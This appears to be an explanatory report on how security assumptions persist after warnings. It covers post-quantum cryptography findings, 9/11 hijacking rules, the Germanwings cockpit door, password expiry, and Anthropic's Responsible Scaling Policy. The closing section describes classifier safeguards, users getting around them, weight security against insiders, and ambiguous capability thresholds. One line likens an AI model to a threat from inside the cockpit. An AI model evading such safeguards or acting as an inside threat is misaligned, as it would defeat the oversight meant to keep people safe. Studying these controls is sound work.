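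Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, says of the migration dates that some organisations had treated as optional, "These aren't optional." Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, while testing unreleased models. Both companies have brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

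Officials have not named the affected algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that they are elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the web. The NSA's guidance lists these curves among the algorithms to look for and offers larger curves and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, also reasons that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because officials announced no major advance in quantum hardware.

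The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed algorithms as weakened, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too.

### What remained safe

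Neither set of findings breaks ML-KEM or ML-DSA at the sizes people use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the programs that already support ML-KEM. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Web browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both, and the connection would stay private even if Valsorda is right about the curves. By contrast, few systems use ML-DSA for signatures yet. The NSA temporarily accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the elliptic curve P-384 for systems that can't switch.

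Moving too quickly is also risky. Ryan, writing about the lattice papers, thought users of the new standards were more likely to expose data by making a mistake while rushing to replace their keys. Soghoian fears a scramble like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

The December findings also lack the published attack cost that made SHA-1's retirement manageable. The companies are withholding their methods, and Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has halted the labs' cryptography research and proposed rules that would give it a first look at future findings. Secrecy gives defenders time to switch before attackers can copy the methods. But an organisation that relies on 256-bit curves has no published figure from which to estimate Z, and must trust officials' assurances about how long it has.

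## Airline hijacking rules before and after 11 September 2001

Better methods of attack broke MD5 and SHA-1. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used mostly old methods but had a new aim. American airline crews had trained for hijackers who wanted to bargain and survive.

### The Common Strategy

The crews' training followed the Common Strategy, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had worked out with the airlines and the FBI. According to *The Four Flights*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, crews were taught not to try to overpower hijackers or negotiate with them. They were to land as soon as possible, keep in touch with the authorities and stall, giving in to the hijackers if necessary. The police or the military would take over after the landing. Crews also learned to talk passengers out of "heroic" action, according to the Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the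 9/11 Attacks*.

The advice to cooperate with hijackers was sensible for the hijackings that airlines had known. Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers targeted more than 130 American aircraft. Many wanted to go to Cuba, so the pilots took them there, and the passengers usually flew home unharmed. Others wanted money. In November 1971, a man known as D. B. Cooper let his passengers go in Seattle in exchange for $200,000 and parachutes. Using force against hijackers could be much deadlier. About 60 people died on an EgyptAir plane in Malta in 1985, most of them when Egyptian commandos stormed it.

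The FAA's records showed that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. This is weaker support for delay than it seems, because hijackers who mean to kill everyone on board have no reason to wait for days. Delay only made sense if hijackers wanted to live, and one FAA official told the inquiry that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The hijackers also had to have demands that someone could meet, most often asylum or the release of prisoners.

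Other defences depended on the same belief. On 11 September the airlines picked out nine of the 19 hijackers for extra checks, seven through a computer system and two because their identification was inadequate. But airlines only had to scan a selected passenger's checked bags for explosives, or hold them until the passenger had boarded. Holding the bags stops a bomber who plans to stay behind, but not a hijacker who boards with a knife.

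Reinforced cockpit doors would not have helped much either while crews expected to cooperate with hijackers, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report. When some people proposed such doors in early 2001, the head of the security committee at the pilots' union replied that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had "a noose around my flight attendant's neck".

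### Warnings from Algiers and Manila

In December 1994 four Algerian militants seized Air France Flight 8969 in Algiers and killed three passengers. They had the crew fly to Marseille, where they asked for far more fuel than they needed to reach Paris. French commandos then stormed the plane and killed all four. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, concludes that the hijackers most likely meant to blow up the plane over Paris, but may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. A defender of the Common Strategy could also have cited this case, because the hijackers could not fly the plane without its pilots, and the commandos rescued everyone still on board once it was on the ground.

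A few weeks later, police in Manila uncovered a plot to bomb airliners over the Pacific. One of the plotters, Abdul Hakim Murad, told them he had also discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. Officials paid more attention to the bombs. In 1997 a presidential commission on aviation security, led by Vice President Al Gore, reported at length on explosives and did not mention suicide hijackings.

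The FAA's security office was considering the possibility of suicide hijackings by March 1998, and in August 1999 its intelligence analysts listed one among the attacks that Osama bin Laden's followers might try. They thought it unlikely because it would offer no "opportunity for dialogue" to get prisoners freed. This reasoning relied on the old assumption that hijackers want to bargain, which does not hold for a suicide hijacking. In 2000 and early 2001 the FAA told airlines and airports that "fortunately" it had no sign that any group was considering such an attack.

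The Commission found several reasons why the rules stayed the same. Bombs on aircraft had killed far more people than hijackings. No terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, and many officials took this as confirmation that airport checkpoints worked. Yet government reports had documented serious weaknesses in the checkpoints for 20 years. The FAA had to promote the airlines as well as regulate them, and it made rules slowly. Congress told it in 1996 to certify the companies that screened passengers, and it had still not finished by September 2001. One longtime FAA security official described the airlines' approach to security rules as "decry, deny and delay".

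The Commission's strongest criticism is that nobody worked through such an attack from the attackers' side. That would have shown that their main difficulty was finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Intelligence agencies could then have watched for suspicious flight students. An FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about some in July 2001, but the FAA did not see it until well after the attacks. In August the immigration service arrested another, Zacarias Moussaoui, in Minnesota. The CIA's director was briefed about him under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but no warning followed.

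All this is easier to see in hindsight. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. The Commission's staff found no credible, specific intelligence at the FAA about a plan to use hijacked American airliners as weapons. But even without evidence of a specific plot, the FAA could have told crews that a hijacker might want to crash the plane. Telling them to fight every hijacker would have been a harder decision, because most earlier hijackers had wanted to live.

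### United 93

United Airlines Flight 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. By 9:03 two hijacked planes had hit the World Trade Center. At 9:07 air traffic controllers in Boston asked the FAA's command centre to tell pilots in the air to secure their cockpits, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the centre did. Some FAA officials later said that warning the pilots was the airlines' job. Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United, began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached Flight 93 at 9:24, and the captain, puzzled, asked him to confirm it.

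The hijackers attacked at 9:28. They forced the passengers to the back and said there was a bomb on board, as earlier hijackers had often done. The passengers and crew telephoned people on the ground, and in at least five of the calls they discussed the attacks on the World Trade Center. According to one caller, they voted on whether to rush the hijackers. The revolt began at 9:57, 29 minutes into the hijacking. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the plane to throw the people rushing them off balance, and a few minutes later the hijackers crashed it into a field in Pennsylvania. Everyone on board died, but the plane was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where the target was the Capitol or the White House.

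The passengers on United 93 could change their response to a hijacking faster than any regulator could because they needed nobody's permission and had only one plane to think about. They had also learned from the news from New York what the hijackers wanted, so they had nothing to gain by cooperating. Luck played a part too, because their flight left late and they had time to find this out. Passengers on United 175, which hit the second tower, had also talked of storming the cockpit, but they had about 20 minutes at most and far less information.

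### New doors and new training

The official changes came much more slowly:

| Date | Change | Time since the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2001 | The FAA lets airlines fit temporary bars and locks to cockpit doors | 4 weeks |
| 19 November 2001 | Congress orders stronger doors and new crew training | 10 weeks |
| 15 January 2002 | The FAA issues its standard for permanent doors | 4 months |
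| 18 January 2002 | Legal deadline for the FAA's new guidance on crew training | 4 months |
| 9 April 2003 | Deadline for the permanent doors | 19 months |

The FAA acted very fast by its usual standards. It issued the January rule, *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), without consulting the public first. It could do so partly because an international working group had been studying cockpit protection since 1999. The rule requires doors to withstand blows of 300 joules, 50% more than the highest level in an existing American door standard, and to stop handgun bullets and grenade shrapnel. According to the FAA's *Security Considerations on the Flightdeck of Transport Category Airplanes* (2005), the agency put six amendments on doors into effect immediately and was still answering comments on them in April 2005.

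Most of the remaining delay came from designing, approving and fitting the doors. By the deadline, airlines had installed them on more than 10,000 aircraft, typically at $30,000 to $50,000 each, according to Breaking Travel News' *Airlines Meet FAA's Door Deadline*. The temporary bars and locks secured cockpits in the meantime, although the FAA had to waive some safety rules, such as those on how a door behaves if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. Other countries had until November 2003, the deadline set by the UN's aviation agency, TravelDailyNews reported.

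Crew training also took longer than it appears from the table, since airlines had to turn the FAA's guidance into courses and then train their staff. Behaviour on board changed sooner. On 22 December 2001, before the guidance was due, Richard Reid tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, and flight attendants and passengers overpowered him.

The attacks are an unusually clear forcing event, and the first permanent rule followed in four months. The date of the warning is less clear. The institutional lag is about seven years if counted from the Air France hijacking, but people could interpret that event in two ways. The lag is about two and a half years if counted from the FAA's August 1999 paper, which described the danger more precisely. However, that paper was internal and called the danger remote.

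### An old method with a new aim

The hijackers' main weapons were knives with blades under four inches, which the airlines' checkpoint guide allowed. They also used mace or pepper spray on at least two flights, and their bombs were probably fake. In 1993 officials had rejected a ban on all knives because small blades were hard to detect and more sensitive equipment would have caused too many false alarms. Early behavioural detection also had a problem with false alarms.

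The hijackers cleared the front of the cabin and told passengers on some flights that the plane was returning to an airport. The Commission's staff concluded that the crews had no reason, at that point, to depart from their training. The hijackers flew the planes themselves, which was new. Four of them held FAA pilot certificates, earned through ordinary flight training in the United States.

Security agencies tend to watch for new weapons, and checkpoints can be improved to find them, but no checkpoint could show that a man with a legal pocketknife wanted to die. A change in attackers' aims can also make a defence useless in one morning, whereas SHA-1 weakened over many years and cryptographers could measure its decline. However, the 11 September attack relied on passengers and crews believing that the hijackers wanted to bargain, and it began to fail as soon as the people on United 93 learned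 that they did not.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

The new cockpit doors were also based on an assumption, that the pilots inside could be trusted. On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The captain left the cockpit, and within 30 seconds the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend almost to sea level. The cockpit recorder picked up the entry buzzer, calls from the cabin and what sounded like violent blows on the door, but the captain could not get back in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

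BEA's *Final Report* (2016), from the French accident investigators, describes how the cockpit door lock works. If both pilots seem to have collapsed, a crew member outside can enter an emergency code. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and then the door unlocks for five seconds. But anyone inside can override the code by moving a switch, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. Without that switch, a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code and then enter the cockpit.

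The BEA found that the officials who required stronger doors had assumed the threat came from outside the cockpit and had not fully considered one from inside. A barrier against outsiders does not protect against a threat from behind it, whether that is a pilot or, as some AI safety frameworks now consider, an AI model. There had been warnings of this threat too. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to the ground while someone knocked on the door. The crash killed 33 people.

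A weaker door would not necessarily have saved the Germanwings flight. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit while the relief co-pilot was pushing the plane into a dive, but he could not regain control, and 217 people died. The pilot who poses the danger can also be the one outside the cockpit. In 2012, a JetBlue captain who had become incoherent left the cockpit and tried to return, but passengers restrained him while the first officer diverted and landed safely.

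Three days after the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. Euronews (2015) reported that some airlines already did this, but Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not. The FAA had suggested a similar procedure in its 2002 rule so that someone could open the door if the remaining pilot collapsed. The BEA thought a second person would make a pilot's suicide harder, though such suicides had happened with two pilots present, and it noted that the extra person could also be a threat. It did not recommend making the practice compulsory, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). In 2016 EASA let each airline decide based on its risk assessment, and Lufthansa's airlines dropped the practice the following year.

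The BEA also considered fingerprint locks, a key for the pilot who steps out, and a toilet inside the secure area. It recommended none of them, because each would weaken the protection against outsiders or add cost for little extra security, and it judged attacks by outsiders the greater danger. That judgement is reasonable but hard to check, because nobody can count the hijackings the doors have prevented and weigh them against the 183 deaths in the Mozambican and Germanwings crashes.

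Most of the BEA's eleven recommendations dealt with pilots' health instead. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the airline nor the authorities knew. German rules were unclear about when a doctor could break confidentiality to protect the public, and the co-pilot probably feared losing his licence if he reported the illness himself.

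## What forced the changes, how long they took and which warnings came first

The FAA issued its standard for stronger cockpit doors four months after the 11 September attacks. Most of the other changes took much longer, and some had no single triggering event. The times in the table start from the earliest warning that fits each case. MD5 and SHA-1 have separate rows because their histories were very different.

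| Case | Stale assumption | First public warning | Forcing event | Official replacement | Years from warning to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network perimeter | Attackers are outside the network | Cheswick's paper, 1990 | SolarWinds breach, 2020 | Order on zero trust, 2021 | 31 |
| Virus signatures | New malware resembles old malware | Cohen's paper, 1984 | No single event | Order on EDR, 2021 | 37 |
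| Orange Book | Security means keeping secrets on a shared computer that rarely changes | Naval Research Laboratory's work, 1984 | None | Common Criteria, 1999 | 15 |
| MD5 | Nobody can make a useful collision | Dobbertin's advice, 1996 | Forged certificate authority, 2008 | Ban on use in signatures, 2011 | 15 |
| SHA-1 | Collisions cost too much to find | Wang's attack, 2005 | The same attack | NIST's instruction to agencies, 2006 | 1 |
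| Hijacking rules | Hijackers want to bargain and live | Air France hijacking, 1994 | 11 September 2001 | Standard for cockpit doors, 2002 | 7 |

Several of these figures could reasonably be different. The perimeter's lag falls to 17 years if counted from the Jericho Forum's campaign instead of Cheswick's paper. The 1984 criticism of the Orange Book concerned only its secrecy rules, and the Air France hijacking was an ambiguous event rather than an argued warning. The two longest lags end with the same document, Executive Order 14028, so they are not fully independent, and both partly reflect how slowly the US government writes rules about computers.

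Where there was a clear forcing event, most of the delay usually came before it. For MD5, 12 of the 15 years came before the event, and for the perimeter, all but five months did. The method partly guarantees this pattern, because historians find a forcing event by looking back from a rule and tend to pick something that happened shortly before it. If the order had come in 2011, Operation Aurora would probably be in the table instead of SolarWinds. The pattern is therefore only limited evidence that institutions act quickly once they see the harm.

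### Patterns and exceptions

In every case, some experts knew about the weak assumption years before the default changed or, with SHA-1, at least before an attack was practical. Some of them worked on the defence, so ignorance among specialists explains little of the delay.

Exceptions often piled up before a defence was replaced. AstraZeneca's firewall was full of undocumented rules, designers exempted trusted programs from the Orange Book's secrecy rules, and NIST extended its first deadline for SHA-1. Each exception let somebody do their job, but the defence covered less as they accumulated. The Common Strategy, which told crews how to respond to a hijacking, is a counterexample. It had no growing list of exceptions and seemed to work until it failed on 11 September 2001.

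Tests also fell behind what they tested, most clearly under the Orange Book. An outdated test can keep producing good results, which makes it hard to notice that the test no longer covers the main danger.

Sellers had less influence than their critics sometimes suggest. When a Symantec executive called antivirus dead, the company still earned much of its revenue from it. Manufacturers were too slow for the Jericho Forum, whose co-founder David Lacey said in 2004, according to Spencer and Pizio, that companies such as Microsoft were planning products for years ahead, while customers wanted them "in two years' time, or even today". But vendors often lost money on highly rated Orange Book products, and hardly anyone's income depended on SHA-1.

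Official rules mostly followed visible harm. SHA-1 is the main exception, because NIST acted before anyone had found a collision.

### Password expiry

Password expiry rules require people to change their passwords at regular intervals, often every 90 days. They are a good example of institutional lag because researchers measured how well the rules worked, the official advice later reversed, and surveys have tracked how companies responded.

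The rule was meant to make stolen passwords out of date before thieves could use them and to limit the time attackers had to guess them. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, argued in 2006 that the practice came from military mainframes of the 1970s, which were not on a network. A 2017 article on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, recounts this history. The rule also assumes that the new password has little to do with the old one.

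Press accounts usually blame Bill Burr, who wrote an appendix on passwords for NIST in 2003. Reilly (2017) reports in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* that Burr told The Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." Reilly attributes to Burr the advice to mix different kinds of characters and to change passwords every 90 days.

The second attribution looks wrong. The appendix, which NIST published in 2004 as part of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, has no 90-day rule. Its examples use changes every two years and every ten years, and even those were hardly necessary. One example aims to give an attacker at most a 1 in 2^14 chance of guessing a password during its life. Burr estimated that an eight-character password that met the rules had 30 bits of entropy, which makes it about as hard to guess as a random choice from 2^30 possibilities. The attacker can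 therefore have

2^30 / 2^14 = 2^16 ≈ 65,000 guesses

In the example, the system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses and requires a new password every two years. That allows 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses. At the same rate, an attacker would need about 30 years to make 65,000.

Burr had little evidence for the estimate of 30 bits. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he looked for data, found none, and was under pressure to finish. The appendix notes the lack of data and calls its figures a rough rule of thumb. It also predicts that people will satisfy complicated rules in the most obvious way, with a capital letter at the start and punctuation at the end. Many organisations adopted the rules anyway. Password expiry was already old by then, since the Defense Department had issued a password management guideline in 1985.

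### The University of North Carolina study

The University of North Carolina made its staff and students change their passwords every three months. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) used the university's password records to make the first large measurement of whether forced changes keep an attacker out. They obtained 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, with four to 15 successive passwords per account, and recovered 31,075 of the passwords.

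They then simulated an attacker who knows an old password and tries to guess a later one. Their program made small edits to the old password, such as replacing a 1 with a 2, doubling an exclamation mark or moving the digits to the front. The largest search used 534 edits in sequences of up to three. The program learned which edits to try first from four-fifths of the accounts, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

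The program found the later password for 41% of the 7,752 usable accounts, taking under three seconds on average when it succeeded. This assumes an offline attack, in which the attacker can check guesses without going through a login page. Login pages often lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but a shorter search broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. People also repeated such edits, so the offline success rate rose to 63% among accounts whose owners had made them before.

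The sample leaves out accounts for which the researchers had recovered no usable old password, and their owners may have been more careful. Even if the edits had failed on all of those accounts, the program would still have broken about 31% of the total. But the forced change kept this attacker out of most accounts, so expiry had some value. The researchers had no similar group of users without expiry, so they could not tell whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

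Earlier critics had focused on the money and staff time that passwords took up. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published a study of the problem in 1999, after accountants at the telecoms company BT noticed that the cost of helping staff with passwords was tripling every year. Bentham's Gaze reports that Sasse later found staff in many organisations might spend up to 30 minutes a day entering, creating and recovering passwords. Password expiry accounts for only part of that time.

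### NIST's reversal and the companies that kept the rule

In June 2017, NIST advised organisations not to make people change passwords periodically. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and often just increase a number in the old one. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned this recommendation into a prohibition by changing "should not" to "shall not". Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

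The reversal came 18 years after Adams and Sasse's paper and seven years after the North Carolina study. No single breach forced it. Britain had issued similar guidance in 2015, and Germany's federal security office, the BSI, stopped recommending password expiry in 2020.

Many German companies kept password expiry after the BSI's change. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, compared surveys from before and after it. In 2019, 39 of 54 companies mentioned expiry when describing their password policy. In January 2023, 28 of 80 (35%) did, and the figure rose to 45% when companies were asked directly. The rule had also become milder, with the share of companies requiring a change every 90 days falling from 33% to 6%. The samples were small and came from readers of the BSI's newsletter, who probably follow its advice more closely than most companies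 do, so the true share of companies with expiry may have been higher.

Some of the companies that kept password expiry may have been following the new advice. The BSI wanted companies to check for signs of a compromised account instead, but those that couldn't were still allowed to consider regular password changes. Of 66 respondents who described their company's checks, 25 said it had no technical ones. Their reasons included a lack of time, money or staff, and false alarms from earlier attempts. But the survey found no statistically significant link between having these checks and dropping expiry, so the need to set up checks first doesn't explain much of the delay.

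### Audits, contracts and incentives

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their company still used password expiry. Seventeen thought it improved security. Others said they had to use it, citing official requirements (five), their chief executive or internal policy (four), or their customers (three). One company was already dropping the rule but said "the auditor still has to be convinced."

A rule is hard to withdraw once other organizations have copied it. Suppose a standards body recommends password expiry, an auditor adds it to a checklist, and a large customer puts the checklist into its contracts. If the standards body withdraws the recommendation, the supplier still has to obey the contract, and the customer may not review its terms for years. Old payment card rules helped keep up demand for antivirus software in the same way. Changes reach certified companies faster because certification,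 unlike a private contract, has a fixed renewal schedule. German companies can use the BSI's catalogue to obtain a certificate that lasts three years, with an audit every year, so a change in the catalogue should reach them within three years.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, offered a more general explanation. He argued that security tends to fail when the people who could protect a system don't bear the loss. His example was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively.

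The incentives behind expiry are similar. A security manager who drops the rule may get the blame for the next breach, but the time staff lose by following the rule doesn't come out of the manager's budget. That may be why BT's accountants noticed the problem before its security department did.

Anderson's other argument is that buyers can't judge quality. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers will pay the average, $2,000, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $1,000. Security products have the same problem, because a customer who suffers no breach can't easily tell whether the product worked or nobody attacked. Managers therefore often buy from a well-known company,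 even if they know the product is poor, because nobody is likely to fire them for it, and this habit favours established methods.

Anderson thought the Common Criteria had made the incentives for independent testing worse. The government tested products that it meant to use under the Orange Book, whereas under the Common Criteria the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can look for the most lenient one. Anderson wrote that the approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Those cases are a biased sample, since people rarely call in an expert when a certificate has caused no trouble.

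These incentives explain why antivirus and password expiry lasted so long better than they explain why the Common Strategy did. Airlines stood to lose aircraft, crews and passengers if their hijacking rules failed, but they kept the rules because they had worked before.

Cost also affects adoption. Gerlitz and colleagues contrast password expiry with HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. In 2015, when a web standards group began to encourage HTTPS, about 32% of pages visited with Firefox supported it. By 2022, nearly 80% of web servers did. The two measures differ slightly, but the rise was large. A new organisation, Let's Encrypt, had started giving away the necessary certificates, which many website owners previously had to buy.

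### Predictions that came early or failed

A history of only the paradigms that were replaced can't show how often warnings are wrong. Suppose experts publish well-argued warnings about 100 defences, and ten of those defences later fail. A historian who studies only the ten failures will find an early warning for each, even though the other 90 warnings were wrong.

The best-known premature forecast was about passwords. In February 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told a security conference that people would rely less and less on passwords, and the press reported this as a prediction that passwords would die out. He was right that people reused passwords and wrote them down, but 78 of the 80 companies in the 2023 German survey still used passwords.

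Gates was partly right, because passwords are less often used alone. Among surveyed German companies, the share requiring a second proof of identity, such as a hardware token, rose from 22% in 2019 to 51% in 2023. Passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key, are spreading slowly. Identity Week's *New FIDO Alliance and HID study reveals major gap* reports that 93% of organisations have at least started to adopt them, but only 13% have deployed them at scale. The FIDO Alliance promotes passkeys, so it has no obvious reason to understate their progress. Biometric Update's *Digital identity research warns of password debt as enterprises delay IAM rollouts* describes a separate industry study, which found that adoption of passwordless logins had levelled off after surging the year before.

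The North Carolina researchers suggested dropping password expiry, which NIST later did, and abandoning simple password logins in the longer term. Their data showed that both were weak, but the second suggestion was premature. A company can end expiry by changing a setting, whereas to replace passwords it needs new software, devices for every user and a way to help people who lose them.

In 2003 the research firm Gartner wrongly predicted that intrusion detection systems would be obsolete by 2005. It called them a market failure and advised companies to spend the money on firewalls instead. Its complaint about false alarms was fair, as Axelsson's calculations had shown three years earlier, but engineers reduced the problem. Behavioural detection became the default, and the firewall lost its central role.

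Some predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. The Jericho Forum declared in 2007 that "De-perimeterization has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". The Forum was largely right about the perimeter, but a security manager could not have used that sentence to decide when to replace anything.

### Which signs are worth trusting

Comparing successful predictions with failed ones suggests that a proven weakness isn't enough to make a defence obsolete. It also matters whether people have something affordable to use instead.

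| Warning | Had someone demonstrated the weakness? | Was an affordable alternative ready? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perimeter leaves the inside soft, 1990 | Yes | No | Official change after 31 years |
| Intrusion detection is a failure, 2003 | Yes, false alarms | No | It improved and spread |
| People will rely less on passwords, 2004 | Yes | No | Passwords remain common |
| MD5 collisions are practical, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Ban on use in signatures after seven years |
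| Forced password changes are predictable, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Official reversal after seven years |

A warning therefore deserves the most weight if it identifies the failing assumption, includes a demonstrated attack on the defence people use, and comes when a replacement is ready. A published measure that keeps getting worse, such as the falling cost of finding a SHA-1 collision, is better still, but few fields have one.

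Exceptions and patches are weaker signs. Passwords have gained minimum lengths, required symbols, expiry dates and second factors over decades without disappearing. Announcements that a technology is "dead" are even weaker signs, especially when they come from a company with a replacement to sell, as Symantec had.

These signs would not have helped much with the 11 September attacks. Nobody had demonstrated a suicide hijacking against an American airliner, and the FAA's paper on the danger was internal.

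The evidence for all this is thin. Even if the five main cases were a random sample of security changes and all five had early warnings, up to 45% of such changes could still come without one, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, five warned cases in a row would turn up about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The cases are also not random, and two of them share an executive order. The signs in the table are weaker evidence because they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. A fair test would start with a list of warnings from, say, 1995, compiled without regard to what happened later, and count how many of the defences fell.

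## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: fixed thresholds and inconclusive tests

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first AI safety framework, eight times since September 2023. By February 2026 it had said publicly that some of the policy's assumptions had not held up.

### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

The policy relied on if-then commitments, each linking a capability threshold to a set of safeguards. This design is appealing because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly.

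Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could produce some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

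Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

The plan assumed that thresholds would be clear enough for people to agree on whether a model had passed one, and that tests could determine this quickly enough to be useful. It also relied on governments, because Anthropic expected that no single company could provide some of the later safeguards, such as protection against hackers working for a powerful state. It hoped that by then the evidence from its own tests would have persuaded governments and rival developers to act too.

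### The versions so far

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces if-then commitments and AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the interval between tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the insider threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
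| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives a trust that oversees the company power to approve outside reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The current version |

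Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Anthropic had problems with the tests within a year. In October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay.

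Another 2024 finding was more serious. The original policy called for a safety buffer, so that a test would give warning before a model trained with about six times as much effective computing power reached the threshold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It admitted that existing techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. So 16 months before the rewrite, the company already knew that its tests could not reliably measure how far a model was from a threshold.

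### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Under its plans from October 2024, if a user asked for help with a biological weapon, one classifier, a smaller AI model trained to recognise dangerous content, would check the request. Another would check the answer as the main model wrote it and could interrupt it. Slower, more thorough classifiers would review conversations afterwards. If a user got around these safeguards, a response team would try to close the gap. Vetted users, such as safety testers, could get looser controls.

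Anthropic borrowed heavily from newer security practice in its plans to protect the model's weights. Employees would get temporary access with the fewest permissions they needed, and more than one person would have to authorise it. Their computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to set up decoy weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone tried to take them.

However, version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the safeguards, reduced the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covered. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the attackers it excluded had legitimate access, like those whom the network perimeter and the reinforced cockpit door had failed to stop.

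### Anthropic's assessment in February 2026

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic reported that the ASL-3 part of the policy had worked. The policy had led its staff to develop better classifiers, and the safeguards had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Anthropic also took some credit for rivals' adoption of similar frameworks and for the laws that now require them, and it noted that some companies had added classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and METR had been promoting the same idea. But the classifiers are a concrete result of the policy, and a company seems unlikely to have built them so early without some kind of deadline.

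The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models were clearly close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this range a "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stricter safeguards to these models as a precaution, which protected the public from them. But a company has a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act if it isn't sure its own model is dangerous.

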